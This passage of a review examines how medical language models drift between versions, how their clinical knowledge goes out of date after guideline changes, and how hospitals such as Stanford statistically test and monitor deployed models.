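Chen, Zaharia and Zou revised the paper to include composite numbers, and the *Harvard Data Science Review* published it in 2024. *Same Name, Moving Target* (Zhang, 2026) reports that GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51% in the revised figures. If half the numbers are prime, 51% is about what a model scores by giving the same answer every time, so the March version, at 84%, was doing more than guessing "prime". Narayanan and Kapoor probably got a different result because they had excluded composites with a factor below 30, which removes easy ones such as even numbers.

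The revision shows a real fall in performance on a fixed test, but not that the model had lost an ability. The June version often skipped step-by-step reasoning even when the prompt asked for it, and a different prompt might have restored the earlier results. But this would be little help to a clinic whose software sends the same prompt every day. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that a change in behaviour can affect users much as a loss of ability would.

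### Clinical tests under the same model name

Geneticists search published articles for laboratory evidence that a patient's gene variant is harmful. Aronson, Machini and colleagues (2023), in *Preparing to Integrate Generative Pretrained Transformer Series 4 models*, tested whether GPT-4 could find and classify this evidence for Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. They posted the paper in December 2023 and published it with later results in *NEJM AI* in 2024. Between December 2023 and February 2024, they ran the same 72 expert-labelled articles 29 times in total across three named GPT-4 versions, with 22 of those runs on one version of GPT-4 Turbo.

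The team set the temperature to 0. For the later runs they also fixed the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, and OpenAI's system configuration code stayed the same, but the answers still varied. Over the last 20 runs, 74% of the articles that the model classed as evidence of harm really were, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs. At that level of variation, two runs of the same version would differ by at least about 14 points one time in twenty. For evidence that a variant is benign, the equivalent gap is about 24 points.

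The evidence of drift is weaker. Results appeared to shift until about January 22 and then settle, but the team had run GPT-4 Turbo only twice before that date and upgraded its software library around the time of the second run. The team acknowledges that run-to-run variation could explain the shift. Mass General Brigham therefore warns that it could be unsafe to use a single run of a test set to decide whether a tool is ready for patients.

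AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, describes a 2024 study in which Mitul Gupta and colleagues put 172 radiology examination questions to four chatbots each month from November 2023 to January 2024. GPT-4 scored 82%, 77% and 74%, while Claude scored 70%, 72% and 73%. The product names stayed the same, but AuntMinnie does not give the underlying versions, so the vendors could have replaced any of the models.

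GPT-4's decline amounts to about 14 questions. Without repeated runs in the same month, nobody can tell how much of that was ordinary variation. GPT-3.5's drop from 71% to 58% between November and December is harder to attribute to chance. It then recovered to 62%.

Models seem to change much less over a single week. Al-waqeerah, Bashah and colleagues (2026), in *AI in respiratory care*, asked six chatbots 90 questions from the 2025 GOLD report, an international COPD guideline, every day from December 4 to 10, 2025. All but Grok and Manus displayed a version name. No chatbot's results differed significantly from day to day.

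A week is too short to show much about updates, so the study is more useful as a measure of run-to-run variation. ChatGPT-5 answered between 54 and 58 of the 60 yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions correctly each day, or 90% to 97%. Because the comparison used daily totals, it would not show whether a model that answered 57 questions correctly on both Monday and Tuesday had missed the same three each day.

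GPT models also appeared stable at ranking candidate genes for rare diseases. *Assessing the utility of large language models for phenotype-driven gene prioritization* reports 250 experiments run in August 2023 and repeated in June 2024, with accuracy unchanged in 240. However, the study's overall figures imply that only about 12% of its experiments ever produced a correct answer, so most of the 240 were probably wrong both times. In 21 experiments, the model went from completing the task on all three attempts to completing it on none, or the reverse.

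### Clinical tests of successor models

*Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* (Effraimidis, Kasotas and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on 12 multiple-choice cases about thyroid nodules and thyroid cancer in April 2024 and again in March 2025. ChatGPT changed its answer in 4 cases, Copilot in 5 and Gemini in 7. Answers matching guidelines rose from 8 to 10 for both ChatGPT and Copilot, and from 5 to 6 for Gemini.

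The Gemini model tested on the second date was a successor to the first, since Google had moved from version 1.0 Pro to 2.5 Pro. The paper lists only one version each for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Copilot (GPT-4 Turbo). ChatGPT was probably running a successor too, because OpenAI had replaced GPT-3.5 in the chatbot in July 2024. The researchers asked each question once on each date, so some of the changes may be run-to-run variation. In one case ChatGPT switched between repeating a needle biopsy and ordering a molecular test, which was neither an improvement nor a mistake because the guidelines support both.

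Wang, Qin and Wu (2026), in *Performance stability despite iteration*, compared older and newer versions of DeepSeek and ChatGPT on 600 questions from China's 2024 medical licensing examination. DeepSeek scored 92.0% with R1 and 91.0% with V3.2, while ChatGPT scored 87.2% with GPT-4o and 89.3% with GPT-5.2. Neither difference between versions was statistically significant.

Two versions of a model can make a similar number of errors even if many of their answers differ. R1 missed 48 questions and V3.2 missed 54, so between 6 and 102 answers could have changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The researchers used a chi-square test that treats the two sets of answers as if they came from different questions, which makes a real change harder to detect. They also asked each question only once.

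Updates can change a model's safety messaging as well as its accuracy. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models released between 2022 and 2025 the same 500 medical questions, three times each. They counted answers with an explicit disclaimer, such as a statement that the model is not qualified to give medical advice. Advice to see a doctor did not count as a disclaimer. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model, and in an average of 0.97% of answers from the 2025 models.

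The researchers questioned all the models between February and April 2025, so they compared successive generations rather than tracking one model over time. Their closest evidence on updates within a product comes from three snapshots of GPT-4o that interpreted mammograms. The disclaimer rate was 11.7% for the May 2024 snapshot, 1.7% for August and zero for November. A clinic using an alias could have lost the disclaimers without any change in the model's name, and an accuracy test would not have detected the loss. On chest X-rays, however, the rate was higher for Gemini 2.0 Flash (68.8%) than for the older 1.5 Flash (54.1%).

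Poor reporting of versions also makes it hard to combine studies. Zhang criticised a review of mental-health research for pooling four results under the name "GPT-4", although that name had covered several snapshots with different behaviour. Johnson, Leung and Chan, who wrote the review, agreed in *Authors' Reply* (2026) that versions might explain some of the disagreement between studies, but added that nobody could separate this effect from differences in prompts, patients and tasks. Under the TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline, researchers should give the model's name, version and snapshot date.

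### Comparing two versions on the same questions

A hospital can learn much more from an update if it puts the same questions to both versions and compares the answers one by one. Suppose it has 200 questions with known answers:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 158 | 12 |
| Old version wrong | 4 | 26 |

Accuracy falls from 170 correct (85%) to 162 (81%), a drop of 4 points. McNemar's test looks only at the 16 questions on which the versions differ. If the update made the model neither better nor worse overall, each of those would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4:

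p = 2 × [C(16,0) + C(16,1) + C(16,2) + C(16,3) + C(16,4)] / 2¹⁶ = 2 × 2,517 / 65,536 ≈ 0.08

Here C(16,*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions out of 16. A chi-square test that ignores the pairing, like the one Wang and colleagues used, would give a p-value of about 0.29 for the same data.

A p-value of 0.08 is above the usual threshold of 0.05, but it does not show that the update is safe. With 400 questions and the same proportions, the split would be 24 to 8 and the p-value about 0.007. The hospital should also have clinicians read the 12 new errors, since one dangerous dose could matter more than the other 11 errors combined.

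McNemar's test can miss a large change in behaviour. If 30 answers went from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, accuracy would stay the same and the p-value would be 1, although 60 answers had changed. *RADE* (2026) therefore recommends measuring the share of fixed requests whose outcome differs between versions, such as an answer that becomes a refusal. If the outcome is whether an answer is right or wrong, the share in the first example is 16 out of 200, or 8%.

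To interpret that 8%, the hospital needs to know how often the old version's answers changed when it was asked the same questions again. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that Chen, Zaharia and Zou found rates of 2.8% and 7.0% when they repeated questions to the same version. At those rates, an unchanged model would give different answers to about 6 or 14 of 200 questions. Sixteen changes (8%) would be well above 6 but barely above 14.

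This baseline is best measured shortly before the update, while the old version is still available. Five runs of the old version give ten pairs to compare. If two old runs differ on an average of 6 questions, and an old and a new run differ on 16, the update probably caused most of the extra changes. Running both versions on the same day with the same software also rules out a library upgrade like the one that complicated the Mass General Brigham results. The 1,000 answers from running 200 questions five times are not independent, so the hospital should first combine the runs for each question.

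Repeated runs also guard against misleading results when a hospital, wanting to preserve correct answers, tests only the questions that the old version answered correctly. If the model has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, it would get about 20 of 200 such questions wrong on the next run even without an update.

### Using a calibrated AI judge

An AI judge could score free-text answers every week, but the judge is usually a hosted model too. If its vendor updates it, the scores can change even when the model under test has stayed the same.

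Wiese (2026), in *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge*, recalibrated the LLM judge every week to deal with this. The study, which was general rather than clinical, gave the same 240 prompts to three unnamed models each week for ten weeks and collected 7,200 answers. The main measure was correctness, scored from 0 to 5 by trained people who did not know which model had written each answer. As a secondary measure, GPT-4 Turbo judged which of two models' answers was better.

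Each week, people also scored the answers to 30 anchor prompts that the judge had compared. Wiese used the judge's choices to estimate how much it favoured whichever answer came first, and subtracted that preference from its other results:

corrected log-odds = raw log-odds − position bias

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability that the judge picks the first answer divided by the probability that it does not. If the judge picks the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time, the bias is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. Subtracting this bias from the log-odds lowers a raw preference of 70% for the first answer to about 61%.

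The correction raised the judge's weekly agreement with people from 0.38–0.52 to 0.59–0.68 on Kendall's tau, where 1 is perfect rank agreement. The gain is useful but far from enough to replace the human scores. The correction addresses only the judge's preference for answers in a particular position, so a judge that began to favour longer answers could still distort the results.

Human scores stayed stable for one model, rose steadily for another and fell for the third between weeks 5 and 7. Wiese could not explain the decline because the provider published no record of its changes. The paper also reports how much scores varied within a day, but its 7,200 answers include only one per prompt, model and week, so it is unclear how well the reported within-day variation captures differences between runs.

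If the judge begins to rate model A above model B, its ratings alone cannot show whether A has improved or B has got worse. A hospital can avoid this ambiguity by saving the old version's answers and having the judge compare them with the new version's, in random order, while clinicians assess a sample of the same pairs.

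## Medical knowledge that goes out of date

Pinning a model version protects a hospital from a vendor's changes, but the model's advice still goes out of date. The model is trained on text written up to a date called its knowledge cutoff. When a committee later revises a guideline, or a regulator approves a drug for children or issues a safety warning, the model can keep giving the answer that used to be right, a problem called knowledge ageing. This can be harder to spot than an invented fact, because a doctor who looks up an outdated recommendation will find genuine papers that support it.

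### Why older advice persists

Pretraining mixes text from many years and trains the model to predict all of it. Suppose 80 passages give an old dose, 20 give the new one, and nothing else distinguishes them. The model minimises its average loss by giving the old dose a probability of 80%, even if every current guideline recommends the new one.

Older advice has also had more time to spread. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) searched Dolma, the public training text of the OLMo model, for the titles of reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. Newer reviews were mentioned less on average, and the decline was almost steady by year of publication. Papers that reject an old practice add to the imbalance because they usually describe the practice first.

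Collecting fresh web pages only partly corrects this. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) tested which monthly versions of about 5,000 Wikipedia articles various models predicted best. The RedPajama models best predicted versions from 2019, although their training data included a 2023 copy of Wikipedia. New web crawls contained many old pages, and the developers' software had failed to remove near-duplicates.

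### A reversal in intensive care

Critically ill patients often have high blood sugar. In 2001, a Belgian trial found that using insulin to hold it at 80–110 mg/dL reduced deaths in a surgical intensive care unit, and guidelines began to recommend tight control. In 2009, the much larger NICE-SUGAR trial found that tight control increased deaths. Within 90 days, 27.5% of patients under tight control had died, compared with 24.9% of those whose doctors aimed for 180 mg/dL or less, a difference of about one extra death for every 38 patients. Guidelines then moved to a target of roughly 140–180 mg/dL.

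*Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this reversal to argue that models must discard old standards as well as learn new ones. A model that still recommended 80–110 mg/dL could lead staff to give too much insulin. Its cutoff date would not explain the error, because every current model was trained long after 2009.

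Models seem to handle old reversals of medical advice well. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested 12 models on 33 reversals that were years older than the models and 87 recent ones. Accuracy was 88% to 100% on the old reversals and 61% to 90% on the recent ones. The two sets contain different questions, so some of the gap may be due to differences in difficulty. Even so, the risk is probably highest in the first few years after a change, when most of the available text still gives the old advice.

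### How far the cutoff date explains the errors

The strongest case that a model's cutoff date affects its clinical accuracy comes from *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. The researchers generated 363 multiple-choice questions about advice that changed between the August 2021 and June 2023 versions of the Infectious Diseases Society of America's COVID-19 treatment guideline. GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-13B, whose presumed cutoffs preceded the June 2023 version, did much worse than GPT-4o, GPT-5 and LLaMA-3.3-70B, which all scored above 90%.

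The study concludes that recent training data matters more than model size. A model cannot learn advice written after its training, but the two older models were also weaker in general. Questions about advice that stayed the same would show how much of the gap between the older and newer models came from general ability.

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compares each model with itself across guideline years. Its benchmark, TempoMed-Bench, has 721 questions about differences between an older and a newer guideline from the same organisation. Each question offers the current advice, the outdated advice, two other wrong answers and "I don't know". Of the 14 models tested, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored highest, at about 71%. GPT-5's wrong choices were mostly outdated advice, which it chose 15% of the time, compared with 3% for the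 other two wrong answers combined.

Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the newer guideline became more recent, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidance is rarer in the training text, which fits the Dolma counts. Vladika and colleagues found a similar decline on 16,501 questions drawn from Cochrane reviews. Average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year, even though the models' cutoffs were in 2023.

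TempoMed-Bench may show no drop in accuracy at the cutoff partly because a language model wrote its questions. In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) had a language model write questions from mathematics and physics papers, and found no fall in accuracy after the cutoff. When they instead blanked out words in the abstracts, most models did somewhat worse on papers from after the cutoff, by up to about five points. The way the questions were written would not explain why accuracy starts to decline years before the cutoff.

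Vladika and colleagues' other test is weaker evidence that the models' knowledge is out of date. It covers 512 questions on which Cochrane changed its verdict between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". Eight models gave the outdated verdict in 32% to 41% of their answers, but random guessing among the three verdicts would produce it 33% of the time.

Wu and colleagues' benchmark, DriftMedQA, provides even less evidence about the cutoff. They took 195 current recommendations from diabetes and HIV guidelines and wrote a contradictory "pseudo-outdated" version of each, for example by changing an age limit. A language model then turned each version into 11 patient scenarios, for a total of 4,290. Seven models had to endorse or reject the advice in each scenario. GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the outdated advice. These figures imply that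 it endorsed both contradictory versions in at least half of the pairs.

The researchers made up the old versions, so a model that accepts one may not be repeating something it learned. This failure is more like accepting a planted detail, such as "serum neurostatin", than relying on outdated knowledge. In the version published in November 2025, Wu and colleagues renamed the benchmark ConflictMedQA and presented it as a test of conflicting knowledge, which describes it better.

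The October 2026 study removed the cutoff as a possible cause by supplying the new evidence. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, collected 1,709 changes from successive versions of real guidelines. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and supporting text from the new guideline, and asked for an updated recommendation. GPT-5 then judged whether each response recognised the change, was clinically correct, and included every clinically important part of the revision. These are the results for four of the models:

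| Model | Recognised the change | Clinically correct | Fully included it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |

The models may be better than the last column suggests, because the prompt asked for a concise recommendation and a short answer can leave out a detail harmlessly. But two physicians who reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's responses found 144 incomplete, and 61 of those were also clinically incorrect. Outdated content remained in only 5.9% of Qwen3-4B's responses, so most of its failures were of other kinds, such as leaving out a condition that decides which patients qualify for a treatment.

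A model's knowledge can extend no later than its cutoff date, and its knowledge of the preceding years is likely to be patchy. A hospital cannot assume that a model with a January 2026 cutoff gives the advice that was current then.

### Supplying the current guideline

Retrieval works very well when it finds the right document. Ahmed and colleagues gave six open models a short, up-to-date document for each of the 87 recent medical reversals, and every model then answered correctly on at least 86 of them.

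An outdated document can reduce a model's accuracy as much as a current one improves it. GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly on its own, but got 74 of those wrong when given a single outdated document. These documents contained advice that was once correct, and nobody had falsified them.

The prompt strongly affects how often an outdated document misleads a model. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, lost 30% and 37% of their correct answers when they were only shown an outdated document. With an added instruction to follow the document over their prior knowledge, the losses rose to 66% and 75%. Retrieval tools often include a similar instruction, so they depend heavily on an up-to-date library.

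Putting a date on each document helps little. In another experiment, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old recommendation twice, once with a question dated when the recommendation was valid and once with a later date. Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new advice in only 6 of 50 cases. When the prompt stated when the old recommendation had stopped applying, the model switched in all 50. A hospital that keeps old guidelines in its library should therefore mark each withdrawn recommendation with an end date or remove it from the search.

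Open-ended search gives less reliable gains. On TempoMed-Bench's questions about current advice, one set of search tools raised GPT-5's accuracy by 5.6 points and another lowered it by 3.2. In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the software found the correct guideline but then added web pages that conflicted with it. Vladika and colleagues added the first PubMed result to each of their 512 questions. This raised F1 by 3 to 16 points, but every model still scored below 43 out of 100.

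Retrieval can even make a model more likely to contradict itself. Among pairs of old and new recommendations where a model endorsed at least one version, Wu and colleagues measured the share where it endorsed both. Adding current guidelines to the prompt raised this share from 45% to 70% for Llama-3-8B. This may be because the two versions use nearly the same words, so the retrieved text appears to support either one.

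Sometimes the library contains both the old and the new guidance. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommended graded exercise therapy for some people with ME/CFS (chronic fatigue syndrome) in 2007 and advised against offering it in 2021. An ordinary search returns whichever passage best matches the question, even if it is out of date. *ARCagent* (2026) proposes a register of which guidelines conflict and on what, so that the software can show the conflict instead of relying on the model to detect it.

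Stronger instructions are easy to add but do not solve the problem. When Zeng and colleagues instructed Qwen3-4B to put the new evidence first, clinically correct responses rose from 80.2% to 82.6%, but the share of responses that fully included the revision barely changed.

### Further training

Developers can also train a model on the new advice, but early results were poor. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *FineTuneBench*, used OpenAI's and Google's commercial fine-tuning services to teach five models updated medical guidelines and programming code. On average, the models applied the updates correctly to reworded questions or new cases only 19% of the time.

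Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) did better with a small open model, Qwen3-4B, in *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*. They turned recommendations from US cancer guidelines into training questions in four formats. In the best format, the model had to match each of several similar patients to an answer from a shared list. They then tested the model on assigning cancer stages and on HealthBench Professional, a broader test based on clinicians' conversations with chatbots.

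| Method | Cancer staging accuracy | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 57.6% | 0.247 |
| Training with matching questions | 64.8% | 0.263 |
| Training with three other formats | 61.5–62.7% | 0.237–0.253 |
| Retrieval (two methods) | 59.6–60.0% | 0.177–0.195 |
| Knowledge editing (two methods) | 57.9–63.8% | 0.087–0.099 |

Knowledge editing tries to change individual facts without retraining the whole model. Here it made the model's other clinical answers much worse, and retrieval made them somewhat worse. The matching questions avoided this harm, but the 7.2-point gain may not come entirely from updated knowledge, because the staging test covers current rules in general, not just those that changed. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67.3% without any update, so switching to a stronger model may help more than retraining a weak one.

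Training and retrieval can work together. Wu and colleagues trained three small models to prefer the current version of each recommendation to the outdated one. When they added retrieval, Llama-3-8B's share of contradictory endorsements fell to 26%. However, they built the test scenarios from the same 195 pairs they used for training. The result shows that a model can apply memorised advice to new patients, but it would need another round of training when the recommendations change.

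### Building a local test from dated changes

A hospital can measure how outdated its own tool has become by testing it on recent changes in the specialties it covers. *FineTuneBench* drew 125 such changes from *NEJM* Guideline Watch and the clinical reference UpToDate, and its format is easy to copy. Each item has a question, the old answer, the new answer and a short patient case. One item concerns pitolisant, a narcolepsy drug that US regulators first approved for adults and later for children aged six and over. The case describes a seven-year-old whose first treatments have failed and asks whether pitolisant is an option, to which a model with outdated knowledge will answer no.

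1. **Collect and check the changes.** Record the date of each one. A clinician should confirm that the old source supports the old answer, that the new source supports the new one, and that the difference matters for patients. Zeng and colleagues used similar criteria, and 1,709 of their 1,849 candidates passed.
2. **Add controls.** Include an equal number of questions of similar difficulty about advice that has not changed. Without them, a weak model looks like an outdated one.
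3. **Write realistic questions.** Clinicians should write at least some of them, since questions from a language model can hide a drop after the cutoff. The questions should not hint that anything has changed.
4. **Run the tool in three ways.** Test it without retrieval, then with the library as clinicians use it, and finally with the current document removed and the old one left in. The last run shows what would happen if the library fell behind. Repeating each question several times helps separate ageing from run-to-run variation.
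5. **Sort the answers.** Count current advice, outdated advice, other errors and abstentions separately, and compare changes from before and after the model's cutoff.

Suppose a tool without retrieval answers 54 of 60 control questions correctly (90%) but only 39 of 60 questions about changed advice (65%). If 16 of its 21 errors on the changed questions repeat the old recommendation, outdated knowledge is a much better explanation than general weakness. With only 60 questions, the true share of outdated answers could be anywhere from about 17% to 39%. If adding retrieval raises the score on changed advice to 54 of 60, it is making up for most of the model's outdated knowledge.

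The answer key needs updating too, because an outdated key can lead a hospital to reject the better model. Huang and colleagues also tested their model on older lung cancer questions whose key no longer matched the guidelines. After the best training, its score on those questions fell from 32.7% to 23.2%, while its accuracy on lung cancer cases with a current key rose from 44.8% to 58.4%.

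## How hospitals monitor a model in use

Fixed test questions can show that a model has changed, but not how often it makes mistakes on the patients and records it handles every day. To find that out, a hospital has to keep checking the model's real output. The work is a loop:

1. Log every request, with the date, prompt, retrieved documents, output and model version.
2. Draw a random sample of outputs each week or month.
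3. Score the sample, using clinicians or an AI judge whose accuracy clinicians have measured.
4. Compare the error rate with a baseline from before launch or soon after it.
5. If the rate has risen, look for the cause in the input data, prompt, document library and model version.
6. Correct the cause, return to an earlier version or switch the tool off.

With such a log, the clinic treating the hypothetical warfarin patient could have seen that the vendor changed the model in April and that the answers after that no longer included advice to check her INR.

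*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stanford Health Care monitors its AI tools. Each tool has a monitoring plan that specifies what to measure, when to review the results, who must act if they change and what that person should do. The measurements cover system integrity (whether the software runs properly), performance (whether the output is accurate) and impact (whether the tool still benefits clinicians and patients).

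Such detailed plans seem rare. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, examined 25 reviews of clinical AI. The reviews consistently recommended monitoring but showed little agreement on what should trigger action or what to do next, and evidence from live systems was sparse.

### Why conventional risk models decline

Developers train a conventional risk model on the records of a particular group of patients to make one prediction, such as whether a patient will develop sepsis. Its accuracy can fall when the patients or the records change, even if the model stays the same.

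In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four such systems for 18 to 24 months at one large healthcare organisation. They predicted risks or supported diagnosis using health records, laboratory results or measurements from scans. The paper does not describe any of them as a language model, so the study is only an indirect guide to how language models behave.

The study tracked discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is the ability to rank patients by risk, and AUROC measures it as the probability that a patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than one who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how well the predicted risks match how often the outcome occurs. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal, and a lower slope means the predictions are too extreme.

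| System | AUROC before launch | First 6 months | Later | Calibration slope before launch | First 6 months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Laboratory-based diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In the later period, the deterioration system also had a calibration intercept of −0.36. If the slope and intercept come from the same fitted line, patients with a predicted risk of 80% had an actual risk of about 65%. The system still ranked patients fairly well, so a hospital that monitored only AUROC could have missed this overestimate for months.

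Kopanitsa concludes that calibration declines before discrimination. The deterioration and sepsis systems fit that pattern, but the scan-based system's AUROC and calibration began to decline at about the same time. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites further support from kidney injury models, whose discrimination stayed stable over nine years while their calibration drifted.

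The loss of calibration was more closely associated with missing and late data than with changes in patient demographics. This does not prove that missing data caused the decline, but the association is useful because a hospital can count missing values immediately, while confirming a diagnosis took two to eight weeks for the laboratory-based system. Counting missing values also makes sense for language models, since a summary tool cannot report a test result that is missing from its prompt.

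### Monitoring shared capabilities

Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that hospitals should monitor language models differently from conventional models. A conventional model depends on new patients resembling those in its training data, so some decline is inevitable as the patient mix changes. The same change need not make a language model worse, because it learned from general text and most clinical tasks were probably outside its training data from the start. Its performance depends more on the prompt, the surrounding software, how current its knowledge is and how staff use it.

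The contrast is sound, but changes in patients can still affect a language model's performance. BioMistral's accuracy fell as Liao and colleagues gave it more discharge summaries to read, so a hospital that began admitting patients with longer histories might see more errors. Kellogg and colleagues themselves expect language models to behave differently across populations, in ways that are hard to predict.

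A hospital may use one model for dozens of tasks, and monitoring each separately is expensive. Kellogg and colleagues propose grouping the tasks by the capability they share. Their preliminary list has ten capabilities, including summarisation, translation and clinical reasoning.

In a hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model in three summarisation tools, for hospital courses, visit notes and patient discharge instructions. Reviewers occasionally find information missing from each tool's summaries, but too rarely to show a pattern. When the hospital combines the three sets of reports, the problem becomes statistically significant, and staff find that it occurs when the input exceeds a certain length. They add a step that shortens the input, which fixes all three tools. The hospital also finds that one rare word fragment, repeated many times in a patient's notes, triggers biased language,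 and it adds a filter to every summarisation tool.

The scenario is invented, and the paper includes no data from a hospital that has tried the approach. Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that their list of capabilities is incomplete, that nobody has settled how often to check or what error rate should trigger an alarm, and that many measures still need human labels. They suggest simple sampling and manual review for hospitals where the computing and staff costs may be too high. They also note that a correction that works for one task may fail for another, and that very high-risk tools, such as one that recommends treatment without human review, would still need their own monitoring.

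The paper recommends saving labour by having AI judges screen the outputs and people review those the judges flag. It also recommends that people periodically check the judges' work, including outputs the judges did not flag. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) suggests first running a judge in "silent mode", where it scores real cases but clinicians do not see the results.

### What Stanford measures

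*Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Stanford monitors ChatEHR, a system that gives language models access to a patient's full record there. ChatEHR has seven automations, which perform fixed tasks such as screening patients for hospice care, and a chat window where clinicians can ask anything about a patient.

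The automations are easier to monitor. For each new one, the team builds a test set with answers that clinicians have agreed on and reruns it whenever a vendor updates or retires the model. The team also periodically re-extracts some of the test patients' records, which can reveal a failure in data retrieval or a change in how staff document care.

No fixed test can cover everything users might type. Only ten of the twenty most common medical tasks matched ones in MedHELM, the benchmark that had helped the team choose its models. The team therefore sorts the logged questions by task and checks summaries, the most common kind of output, for errors.

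The checking method is adapted from VeriFact. Software cuts each summary and the patient's record into overlapping passages of 500 characters. For each summary passage, it retrieves up to 200 similar passages from the record, and Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether these support the summary passage. The paper calls a faithfulness error a hallucination if the record does not support the statement and an inaccuracy if the record contradicts it.

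| Per summary | Pilot, July 2025 | After launch, September–December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 447 | 719 |
| Hallucinations | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Inaccuracies | 1.75 | 1.60 |
| Total unsupported claims | 2.49 | 2.33 |
| Summaries with no more than one | 44% | 50% |

The later figures, from a 10% sample of conversations, show no sign that quality fell when ChatEHR expanded from about 150 users to more than 1,000. The small drop in errors is not good evidence that quality improved, either. If errors occurred independently, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in eleven, and more often if errors cluster in difficult records.

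The totals are the judge's uncorrected counts. They also depend on length, because a longer summary has more claims that can be wrong. They are most useful for comparing periods, as long as the judge and the typical summary length stay the same.

### Edits, acceptance and user ratings

Edits and ratings are easy to collect, but they do not reliably measure accuracy. About 5% of ChatEHR's users gave feedback, and two thirds of it was positive. For summaries of a patient's history, 72.6% of ratings were positive, although the judge found an average of more than two unsupported claims per summary. Users may have missed the errors or found the summaries helpful despite them.

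An acceptance rate also depends on what the tool is for. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the hospice automation's suggestions. Stanford's target for another automation, which looks for infections after surgery, is only 10%. That tool is meant to flag many patients so that it misses few infections. A much higher rate could mean it had become too selective.

Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn a draft into the final text. Deleting a "no" counts as one edit but can reverse a clinical finding. Moving a paragraph can count as dozens of edits without changing any facts. Kellogg and colleagues reasonably list edit distance and acceptance rate as measures of user preference, separate from accuracy.

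Even a count of genuine corrections can mislead:

corrections = error rate × share of errors that clinicians catch

A sudden change in how often clinicians edit a model's output is a good reason to investigate, but a steady edit rate does not show that accuracy is steady. Suppose 2% of statements are wrong and clinicians catch 55% of them, the share caught in the children's emergency department trial. They would then correct 1.1% of all statements. If the error rate doubled to 4% while growing trust in the tool halved the share of errors they caught, they would still correct 1.1%.

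### How many outputs to review

Error rates vary from week to week by chance, so a hospital needs a rule for when to investigate. A control chart plots each week's rate against a limit that chance alone would rarely exceed. With a baseline error rate *p* and *n* outputs reviewed, the usual three-sigma limit is:

p + 3 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If 2% of outputs normally contain an error and clinicians review 100 a week, the limit is 0.02 + 3 × 0.014, or 6.2%, so the chart signals at seven errors. False alarms occur about once every five years, but the chart is also slow to detect a real increase. If the error rate doubles to 4%, the chance of seven or more errors in a given week is only 11%, so the hospital will wait more than nine weeks on average for a signal.

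| Outputs reviewed per week | Control limit | Chance of a signal each week if errors double to 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.2% | 11% |
| 300 | 4.4% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 3.3% | 85% |

A hospital can instead compare two longer periods, such as the months before and after an update. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4% at the usual 5% significance level, it needs this many outputs in each period:

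n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

At 100 outputs a week, each period would last more than eleven weeks. If the hospital knows its baseline precisely from years of stable data, about 480 new outputs are enough. With a fixed set of questions, it is more efficient to put each question to both versions of the model.

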